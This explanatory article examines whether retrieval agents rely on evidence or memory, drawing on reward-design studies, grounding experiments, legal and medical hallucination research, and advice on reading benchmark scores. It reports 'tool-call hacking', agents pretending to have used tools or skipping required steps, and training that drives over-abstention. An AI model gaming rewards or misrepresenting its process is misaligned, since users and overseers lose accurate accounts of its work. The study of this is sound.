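Search-R1 improved accuracy on every set, but on Bamboogle and MuSiQue the supported share fell sharply. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, though, and the average supported share across all seven sets rose slightly. With a 30-billion-parameter model, that average rose from 89.3% to 92.3%. These results show that accuracy can more than double while the agent gets hardly any better at finding evidence, but not that rewarding only answers generally makes agents abandon evidence. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) had already called it a "questionable underlying assumption" that training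 for final answers also teaches agents to search well.

### Rewarding retrieval

The correction by Liu and colleagues changes each step's credit by at most 10%, so a correct answer from memory still earns positive credit. It slightly raises the credit for searches up to the first one that returns the answer, even if the agent then answers wrongly. It slightly lowers the credit for later searches and for correct answers given when the agent could have found evidence but didn't.

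The gain came almost entirely from the agent finding the answer in its search results far more often. When the answer was there, the agent's accuracy hardly changed (66.0% before the correction and 66.2% after). Checking whether the results contain the answer's text is also only a weak test of whether they support the answer.

Training on a knowledge graph allows a stricter check. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Margaret Kenyatta, father, Jomo Kenyatta", so a program can determine which facts an agent retrieved. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three agents on a question that identifies an airline by two clues: it flies the Embraer 195, and its home airport is named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. All three answered Kenya Airways. ToG retrieved the father's name but not the airline. PoG retrieved only the fact that Kenya Airways flies this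 aircraft. FoG, the agent the researchers trained, made nine queries and retrieved all four links: the father, the airport, the airline based there and the aircraft.

This was not an isolated case. On GTSQA, a set with 1,622 test questions, PoG answered 39.33% correctly, but its queries returned the correct answer on only 35.70%. Even if PoG got every question in the second group right, that leaves

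$$39.33 - 35.70 = 3.63 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{3.63}{39.33} \approx 9.2\%.$$

At least 9.2% of PoG's correct answers therefore never appeared in anything it retrieved. The true share is higher if PoG ever retrieved the right answer and then gave a wrong one. Memory is a likely source, since PoG's underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, answered 16% to 20% of these questions without a graph. The same subtraction gives a negative number for the other agents, so it doesn't establish anything about them.

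To reward retrieval, Sun and colleagues needed questions whose supporting facts they already knew. They had a language model write a simple question from the graph, then replace a name in it with a smaller question whose answer was that name. Each replacement adds its own facts to the question's evidence, so the finished question comes with a complete set. The agent's coverage, or evidence recall, is the share of this set that it retrieved.

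An attempt earns up to 1 point for its answer, including 0.3 if the answer appeared in a query result. It earns up to 0.5 for valid queries and up to 1 for coverage. If the Kenya Airways question had been used in training, PoG's shortcut would have earned the full point for the answer but only 0.25 for coverage, because it retrieved one of the four facts. A complete search would have earned 1 for each.

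A query gets coverage points only for facts that no earlier query retrieved. When Sun and colleagues rewarded every retrieval instead, the share of queries that fetched an already retrieved fact rose from 8.6% to 29.4%, and coverage on GTSQA fell from 58.64% to 52.21%. When they rewarded coverage only at the end of an attempt, coverage was 54.29%.

They compared FoG with KG-R1, an agent built on the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained on the same data, but without a reward for coverage. The table also includes a version of FoG trained without that reward (all figures in percent):

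| Agent | Accuracy, WikiWebQuestions | Coverage, WikiWebQuestions | Accuracy, GTSQA | Coverage, GTSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-R1 | 73.01 | 74.50 | 47.73 | 54.05 |
| FoG without the coverage reward | 74.35 | 72.91 | 46.97 | 51.43 |
| FoG | 76.93 | 78.34 | 50.52 | 58.64 |

FoG's coverage was 3.84 and 4.59 points higher than KG-R1's, and its accuracy was 3.92 and 2.79 points higher. Comparing FoG with a version that lacks only the coverage reward shows the reward's effect more clearly. The reward added 5.4 and 7.2 points of coverage and 2.6 and 3.6 points of accuracy.

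These results, too, concern access to the evidence rather than its use. An agent that retrieves all four facts and then answers from memory earns the full reward, and Sun and colleagues did not alter any facts to see whether answers changed. However, the higher accuracy suggests that the retrieved facts helped on some questions. Even after this training, FoG missed about 41% of the supporting facts on GTSQA. The method would also be harder to apply to an analyst's disk, where the same fact may be in several files and nobody has listed them all.

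### Rewarding dependence

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) name the underlying problem tool-call hacking. The agent earns its reward by calling tools in the right format and answering correctly, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

Their remedy requires the agent, after each tool call, to state whether the results were helpful and cite the identifiers of those it will use. A program checks that the identifiers exist, which establishes access. Another reward is based on comparing the final answer with the evidence, which assesses support. A third is based on whether the agent becomes less likely to call the cited evidence helpful after it is damaged. This comes closer to testing dependence, but an agent could learn to notice damaged evidence and still take its answer from memory.

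In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) delete the retrieved text from an attempt, keep the agent's reasoning, and have the model answer again. If the answer changes, it depended on the deleted text. Doing this for every attempt would be slow, so they train a small program to predict the result from the model's internal activity. A second program predicts whether the model could have answered closed-book. They retrain both every 25 updates because the predictions become unreliable as the model changes.

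Write $d$ for the predicted dependence and $b$ for the predicted chance that memory is enough. Let $c$ be 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise. The rewards for a correct answer are

$$\text{after searching: } 1 + \lambda d(1-b) - \eta c, \qquad \text{without searching: } 1 + \alpha b,$$

where $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are fixed weights. The agent earns a bonus for relying on evidence when it doesn't know the answer, and a bonus for answering directly when it does. This saves searches, but it is the wrong incentive for an analyst who needs a source for every statement.

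To test dependence separately, Cheng and colleagues took correct answers that followed a search, replaced the fact containing the answer, and counted how often the agent kept its original answer. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Natural Questions:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Kept the original answer (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, search by instruction | 25.0 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
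| Search-R1 | 35.2 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Reward from a GPT-5 judge | 40.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Search-G1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Search-G1 has the best figures in every column, but it improves dependence only slightly because the untrained model already changed its answer 93% of the time. The untrained model could answer only 14% of these questions closed-book, so it had few memorized answers to fall back on, and the result may not carry over to the strongest models. Search-R1 also did better than no training here, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, but the two tests cover different failures. This one includes only attempts in which the agent searched and answered correctly, so it doesn't count answers given without searching.

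People judged the agents' answers to the same 600 questions. They found 36.0% of Search-G1's answers both correct and supported, compared with 35.5% for the agent trained with the GPT-5 judge, a difference well within the margin of error. Search-G1's practical advantage is that it makes fewer searches and doesn't need a judge during training.

Rewarding agents for depending on the evidence can also lead them to accept false evidence. The replacement facts were false, so in the Search-G1 result, a false passage changed a correct answer more than 96% of the time. Training on documents edited to contradict the model's memory would probably make this happen even more often, unless some of the examples also rewarded the agent for questioning a bad source.

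### Instructions to answer only from the sources

Telling an agent to use only the supplied material is much easier than retraining it. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested how closely models follow this instruction. The researchers supplied no facts and scored how well the answers matched the reference, from 0 to 1. Six models averaged 0.299 under a permissive prompt and 0.035 when told to use only the supplied facts. The instruction removed nearly all the correct answers that the models could have given from memory.

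That experiment doesn't show how much the instruction reduces accuracy when the right evidence is present. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six models given only the correct passage chose the right answer 98.7% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 91.3% under one that told them to stay faithful to the context. Refusals rose by only 0.6 points, so most of the 7.4-point drop came from other wrong or unusable answers. The second prompt changed several things at once, including the guidance on when to abstain, so the drop can't be attributed to any one part of it.

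Training a model to follow the same rule can have a larger effect. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested the Trust-Align models, which were trained to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise. Answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger one. Some of this drop is intended, because the benchmark accepts answers from memory and the models had learned not to give them. But the training made the models answer less and abstain more without making them better at judging when to do each.

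Without such training, models usually make the opposite error and answer even when the supplied text is insufficient. Most models in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tended to do this, and larger models were not clearly better. An instruction or an explicit "insufficient data" option can reduce unsupported answers, but neither makes an agent read more carefully.

### Requiring a quotation and checking the result

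The software around a model can enforce some of this. In MuninAI, Fischer and colleagues' assistant for research groups, the reading component receives a paper's full text and must either quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none. After the assistant answers, a separate program flags any cited paper or web address that appears in no tool result. This is a simple form of the verification stage that HippoCamp recommends.

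They ran 199 multiple-choice questions about scientific papers in three ways. The bare model got only the question. The second version also got the five documents that a search ranked highest, and answered once. The third was the full assistant, which could search, read and search again. For the last two, a small language model called MiniCheck split the work into single claims and judged whether a passage retrieved in that run supported each one. These are the results, in percent:

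| Model | Correct, bare | Correct, five documents | Correct, full assistant | Claims supported, five documents | Claims supported, full assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33.7 | 12.6 | 86.9 | 29.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.7 | 21.1 | 87.4 | 28.2 | 54.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.7 | 10.1 | 56.3 | 35.1 | 39.2 |

Without a document, the models answered 34% to 41% of questions correctly, through memory and some lucky guesses. For the two Qwen models, the full assistant roughly doubled the share of supported claims. The share of answers with no supported claims fell from 38% to 3% for Qwen3.6 and from 27% to 7% for Qwen3.8. For gpt-oss-20b, only 21 questions allowed a direct comparison, and the difference was not statistically significant.

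Supplying five documents made every model less accurate than supplying none. The documents were mostly abstracts that lacked the detail in question. Qwen3.6 declined to answer 75% of the time, and the gpt-oss model usually stopped without giving an answer. Qwen's refusals also affect the comparison of supported claims, because MiniCheck scored nearly all 199 Qwen responses, including the refusals, and a sentence such as "the documents do not give this value" will rarely count as supported by a passage. Part of the doubling in supported claims may therefore come from the full assistant declining less often.

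The full assistant also retrieved 26 to 38 passages per question. This could inflate its score, because a remembered claim is more likely to match one of 38 passages than one of five. Fischer and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because MiniCheck compares each version only with its own passages, but that doesn't correct for the number of passages. MiniCheck also misses some real support, because it doesn't credit claims that need two passages together. Its judgments matched human labels well on general question answering, but Fischer and colleagues had no such comparison for scientific answers.

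The judge's result concerns access and support, but an earlier test gives better evidence that the answers depended on the source paper. With the paper removed, the assistant abstained on eight or nine in ten of the questions it had previously got right. Having an explicit way to report a missing source seems to matter, since the upgrade that introduced one during development raised correct abstention from 20.0% to 66.7%.

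Requiring a quotation improves support, because anyone can compare the quoted sentence with the answer. But in about 9% of its positive answers, the reading component quoted a real sentence and misinterpreted it. Fischer and colleagues tested the assistant as a whole, so we don't know how much of its accuracy comes from the quotation rule and how much from reading full papers instead of abstracts.

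A first comparison of supported claims found almost no difference between the versions because the log had left out the passages from two of the assistant's tools. MiniCheck therefore treated claims based on those passages as unsupported. The same false result appeared with two models and in three runs. Any final step that checks claims against passages will fail in this way if its record of what the agent read is incomplete.

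The full assistant is also slow, taking about 4 times as long as the bare model with Qwen3.6, 12 times with gpt-oss-20b and 20 times with Qwen3.8, where an average question took over two and a half minutes. It raised refusals from 3% to 34% with gpt-oss-20b but lowered them from 23% to 7% with Qwen3.6. The gains did not come from more searching. When the developers added a prompt encouraging more thorough investigation, the median number of tool calls rose from 10.5 to 20.5 but accuracy stayed the same.

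## When a correct but unsupported answer can be relied on

A user who already knows that an answer is right doesn't need a source to establish that, and an agent answers faster from memory than when it reads and quotes its sources. But users rarely know in advance whether an answer is right. They usually judge an agent by its benchmark score and then rely on it for questions that the benchmark didn't include.

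### A score that doesn't carry over

Suppose that a model learned the answers to half of a benchmark's questions in training and gets 95% of those right. It has to find the other answers in the files, and gets 40% of those right. Its headline score is

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 67.5\%.$$

When a firm's documents are all private, the agent can't answer questions about them from memory. If those questions are about as hard as the half of the benchmark the agent hasn't memorised, the firm should expect about 40% of answers to be correct. That is three wrong answers in five, rather than the one in three implied by the headline score.

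The firm could also choose the wrong product by relying on this score. A rival that answers 60% of each half correctly would rank lower, but it would answer 20 more of every 100 private questions correctly.

A closed-book score on the same questions helps only in some cases. Write $A$ for the score with files and $c$ for the closed-book score. Accuracy on the questions that the model could not answer closed-book then lies in the range

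$$\frac{A - c}{1 - c} \;\le\; \text{accuracy on the rest} \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{A}{1 - c}\right).$$

The lower end of the range assumes that the model, when it had the files, still correctly answered every question it had answered correctly closed-book. The upper end assumes that it got as many of those questions wrong as possible given the numbers. In this example, a closed-book score of 50% gives a range of 35% to 100%, which is too wide to be useful, so the buyer needs the results for each question.

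When a model can answer few questions from memory, the possible range for its accuracy on the rest is much narrower. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about US law, which practising attorneys had written around new sets of facts. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement on the attorneys' list and its cited sources checked out. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 42.9% with search and 8.7% without tools. With search, its accuracy on the questions it couldn't answer without tools was therefore between 37.5% and 47.0%, so its overall score of 42.9% is a fair guide to how well it answers those questions.

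However, that depends on the strict scoring. Under partial credit, the same model scored 85.4% with tools and 63.0% without them. A benchmark that reported only partial credit would give the model a high score for work it could mostly do from memory.

### Where memory fails without warning

**Facts that changed after training.** Suppose the assistant's training data end in early summer 2025. It may remember that Walmart's management credited more transactions and more units sold in the first three of the four quarters the analyst asked about. If it repeats this for the fourth quarter, the analyst sees four consistent explanations, each linked to the right earnings call. The fourth is wrong, because management cited larger average purchases that quarter. The analyst can't detect the error from the wording, since the same explanation was true of the quarter before.

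Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found an error of this kind when they tested Ask Practical Law AI, a legal research tool, for *Hallucination-Free?*. They asked it when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, and it answered as if the standard were still in force, although the US Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discuss the reversal, and one mentions it in the title. Outsiders can't see which passages the tool's model received, so they can't tell whether the old rule came from the model's memory.

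An answer from memory can be wrong when a document differs from the usual one. Most contracts of some type may require 30 days' notice, while the one on the analyst's disk requires 90. If an assistant answers "30 days" and cites the notice clause, the answer looks plausible because it is correct for most such contracts, but it is wrong for this one. Magesh and colleagues describe how this could happen in law. A model may have been trained on far more text about a general rule than about its exception, and may follow that training even when the retrieved document contains the exception.

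In one example, Ask Practical Law AI was asked whether states in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region in the South, could stop people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. It said yes, but cited an article reporting that the Fifth Circuit's court had ruled the federal ban on possession unconstitutional. In June 2024, after the test, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. This made the tool's answer much easier to defend, even though the answer still contradicted the cited article.

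Private data, such as a supplier's payment terms in a confidential file, isn't in a model's training data, but typical payment terms are. If the model's search finds nothing useful, it can fill the gap with a typical figure, which will look plausible to the user. The user can't check it elsewhere because only the file contains the real one.

Strong models seem to answer from memory when retrieval is poor. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 generally led the official scores in a test on scientific questions, yet scored only 0.417 out of 1 on whether its answers followed the cited text. The researchers conclude that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 answered mostly from memory when the retrieved text was noisy. The score measures only missing support, so some of the unsupported statements may not have come from memory.

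**Disputes in which the source must be shown.** A lawyer who cites the wrong case for a correct statement of law still has a problem. The draft looks finished because each sentence has a case name and page number, and the error appears only when the other side opens the case. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that had counted 2,203 court cases with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tracker's counts don't show how often such errors occur, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

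Even a real source on the right subject may not be enough to support an answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must justify the statement for the relevant place, date and type of proceeding. In one of its examples, an answer gives a flat 30-day deadline and cites a real federal rule on appeals. The rule contains that deadline, but the answer states it too broadly.

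### Legal and medical tools in use

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They compared these with GPT-4 working closed-book. They registered 202 questions in advance and graded the answers by hand, judging correctness separately from groundedness, by which they mean that the cited law really supports the answer. Their illustration is a question about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Obergefell v. Hodges*:

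| Response | Correct? | Support | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | yes | grounded | accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | yes | misgrounded | hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | yes | ungrounded | incomplete |
| No | no | not assessed | hallucination |
| Declines to answer | – | not assessed | incomplete |

Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions, Westlaw on about 42% and Ask Practical Law AI on about 20%. Westlaw hallucinated on a third of the questions and the other two tools on a little over a sixth each. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

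These headline rates don't show how often a correct answer lacked support. The grading scheme distinguishes such answers, but the final labels group them with others. A true statement that cites the wrong case counts as a hallucination, along with false answers, and a true statement that cites no case counts as incomplete, along with refusals.

The study is more useful for showing why poor support is hard to notice. Magesh and colleagues consider a real but misapplied case potentially more dangerous than an invented one. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) explains that a user can reject an invented case on finding that it doesn't exist, but has to read a real one, check whether the passage is binding and still valid, and compare it with the claim. Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing that case. Magesh and colleagues suspect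 that the software was hiding citations to outdated cases, which would remove the link when readers most need it.

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the tools. Newer models aren't always more reliable, though. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

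*Legal Research Bench* gives a more direct figure for 13 models released between February and June 2026. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every requirement on the attorneys' list but failed the source check because a link was invalid or led to something other than the authority claimed. On average, the models passed outright in 27.2% of runs. So about one in seven of the answers that met every requirement (4.3 out of 31.5) had at least one bad source.

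In medicine, the best-known study is SourceCheckup (2025), which used a language model to judge whether cited web pages supported the answers to medical questions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises its findings that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported, and that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. The rate for whole responses is higher partly because a single unsupported statement means the response is not fully supported. A statement can be true even if its cited page doesn't support it, so neither figure is an error rate.

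Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, separated some of the causes. They gave 14 models the same retrieved sections of US heart and diabetes guidelines, asked 222 generated clinical questions, and required an exact quotation for every claim. A judge model then decided whether the quotations alone backed the claim in full. They also searched the sections each model had read for better quotations. These are some of the results, in percent of claims:

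| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports it | Full support after the search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

For Opus 5, nearly half of all claims had full support in the guidelines, but the model quoted only part of that support. It failed to show the full evidence for these claims, which is little indication of where they came from. The remaining 15% are more likely to have been added from memory, although the search may have missed some support.

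Citations to research papers have the same weakness. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used a judge model to check 4,649 genuine citations that three models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) gave in answers to open biomedical questions. The judge found that the cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%, so the exact rates depend on the judge.

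### The case for accepting the answer anyway

Many users only want a true answer. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol gains little from a citation. People also often seem satisfied with AI answers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers to those of other law professors. The professors judged which answer was better for students, and the study didn't check correctness against a known standard, so it is stronger evidence that the answers were useful than that they were reliable.

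Experts also rely on memory. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands described checking a model's output against their own knowledge and gut feeling, and some also looked at the sources. An experienced doctor will often catch an answer that looks odd, but is less likely to catch a typical answer to an unusual case without knowing the patient's record.

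The best argument for memory is that it can correct bad evidence. Suppose memory is right about a fact with probability $m$, the agent's reading of the file is right with probability $e$, and the errors are independent. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of memory are

$$\frac{m(1 - e)}{e(1 - m)}.$$

For a famous date in a badly scanned document, $m$ might be 0.99 and $e$ 0.90, which makes the odds 11 to 1 in favor of memory. For a notice period in a clean contract, $m$ might be 0.60 and $e$ 0.95, which makes the odds about 13 to 1 in favor of the file. An agent that weighs both sources sensibly will be more accurate than one that always follows the file, but it still has to tell the user when the two disagree.

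However, memory is a poor substitute for documents in specialist work. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* tested GPT-4o on 130 neurology questions, four times each. From memory, 60% of its answers were correct, 12% were wrong, and the rest were inaccurate. With guideline documents, 87% were correct and 4% were wrong. The documents could not be tested separately from the model's memory, so the 87% probably reflects both.

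Whether to accept an unsupported answer then depends on the chance of error, the harm an error would do and the cost of checking. If the answer is right with probability $p$, an error costs $L$ and a check that would catch it costs $C$, checking is worthwhile when

$$(1 - p)L > C.$$

If a check costs $10 of someone's time, it is worth doing on the memorised questions in the mixed benchmark, where $p$ is 0.95, when an error would cost more than $200. For the private questions, where $p$ is 0.40, the threshold is about $17.

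It is usually reasonable to accept the answer when little is at stake and the fact is public, stable and widely known. The user also loses little by trying an answer if a mistake would show up at once, as with a spreadsheet formula. It is better to check anything recent, private or unusual, and a dispute requires the source whatever the value of $p$.

Users have to know which $p$ applies, which is difficult because a recalled answer and a researched one can read exactly alike. Even when the answer is right, a good source makes it faster to check. A quoted sentence with a page number might reduce a ten-minute search to a few seconds.

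Some researchers go further and rank support above correctness. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built training data from questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. When the supplied passages contain the answer, they rank a fully supported response above a less supported one before considering which is correct. When the passages don't contain it, they rank a refusal above any attempt, including a correct answer from memory. This ranking suits a lawyer who will check everything against the passages, but it would deny a member of the public with a simple question some true and useful answers.

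### Scoring the process as well as the answer

The position paper *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring only outcomes hides risky behaviour. An agent may skip required steps, pretend to have used a tool or recall an outdated fact, and still give the right answer. The user then gains confidence in a procedure that the agent didn't follow, and nobody can trace the failure when the agent eventually gets something wrong.

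Under one proposal, experts write a checklist for each task, with items such as "did the agent open the race results?". A judge model checks the full trajectory and marks each item yes or no. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, with more weight on steps that matter more. The weights can also reduce or remove the penalty for some uses of memory. For example, recalling a web address may be acceptable, while recalling a critical fact instead of looking it up may not.

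In a small trial on 15 questions from GAIA, o3-mini answered 40.0% correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 33.3%, a difference of one question. But their weighted compliance scores were 44.3% and 70.2%, so accuracy alone would have hidden a large difference in how they worked.

One of five additional questions shows the limits of the method. It asked for the total points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a particular race. GPT-4.1 answered correctly with a compliance score of 84, losing marks because it added the points itself instead of running code. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but answered incorrectly. Adding only five numbers without code seems to carry little risk, so a compliance score partly measures whether an agent works the way the checklist's author would.

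Drozdov and colleagues take the opposite approach and score only the submitted answer, which includes its sources, because different paths can lead to the same result and similar paths can lead to different results. Scoring the answer and its sources is a sensible minimum when a person will check the work. Process checks add the most when nobody will check it, or when future cases will differ from the test, since a shortcut that worked on the benchmark may then fail.

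### What to ask about a reported score

Dammu (2026), in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, a doctoral dissertation, warns that scores can blur recall with reasoning, and access to evidence with its use. A buyer or reviewer can ask for the following:

1. The score on questions that the same model got wrong closed-book, with the number of such questions.
2. The share of answers that were both correct and supported, and whether the grader accepted unsupported ones.
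3. Whether the score gives partial credit, allows several attempts or counts refusals as errors.
4. The exact product version and test date, along with the end date of the model's training data.
5. How many of the documents were private, or newer than the training data.
6. A trial on the buyer's own files, including documents that depart from the usual template. Even 50 questions would normally distinguish 40% accuracy from 67.5%, since the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

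### What to check in a single answer

A user can't rerun the agent on altered files, but can still check whether the answer has support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* suggests asking whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. In practice:

1. Open the source and find the sentence that backs the claim. As Onweller and colleagues point out, a user will almost always find a working link to a relevant page, even when the page doesn't support the claim.
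2. Compare every detail, including the name, number, date and any exceptions. A genuine quotation may cover only half of the sentence it follows.
3. Make sure the source is current and applies to this contract, patient, court or quarter.
4. Be wary of an important sentence with no citation, especially if the sentences around it have one.
5. If the answer is exactly what one would expect in a typical case, look in the document for whatever might make this case different.
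6. Ignore how confident the answer sounds, since Brilli and Georgila's model was about as confident with false names as with real ones. The number of citations is no better a guide. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

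A citation can pass these checks even if the system added it after writing the answer. The user then has support for this answer, but no assurance that the agent will read the file next time.
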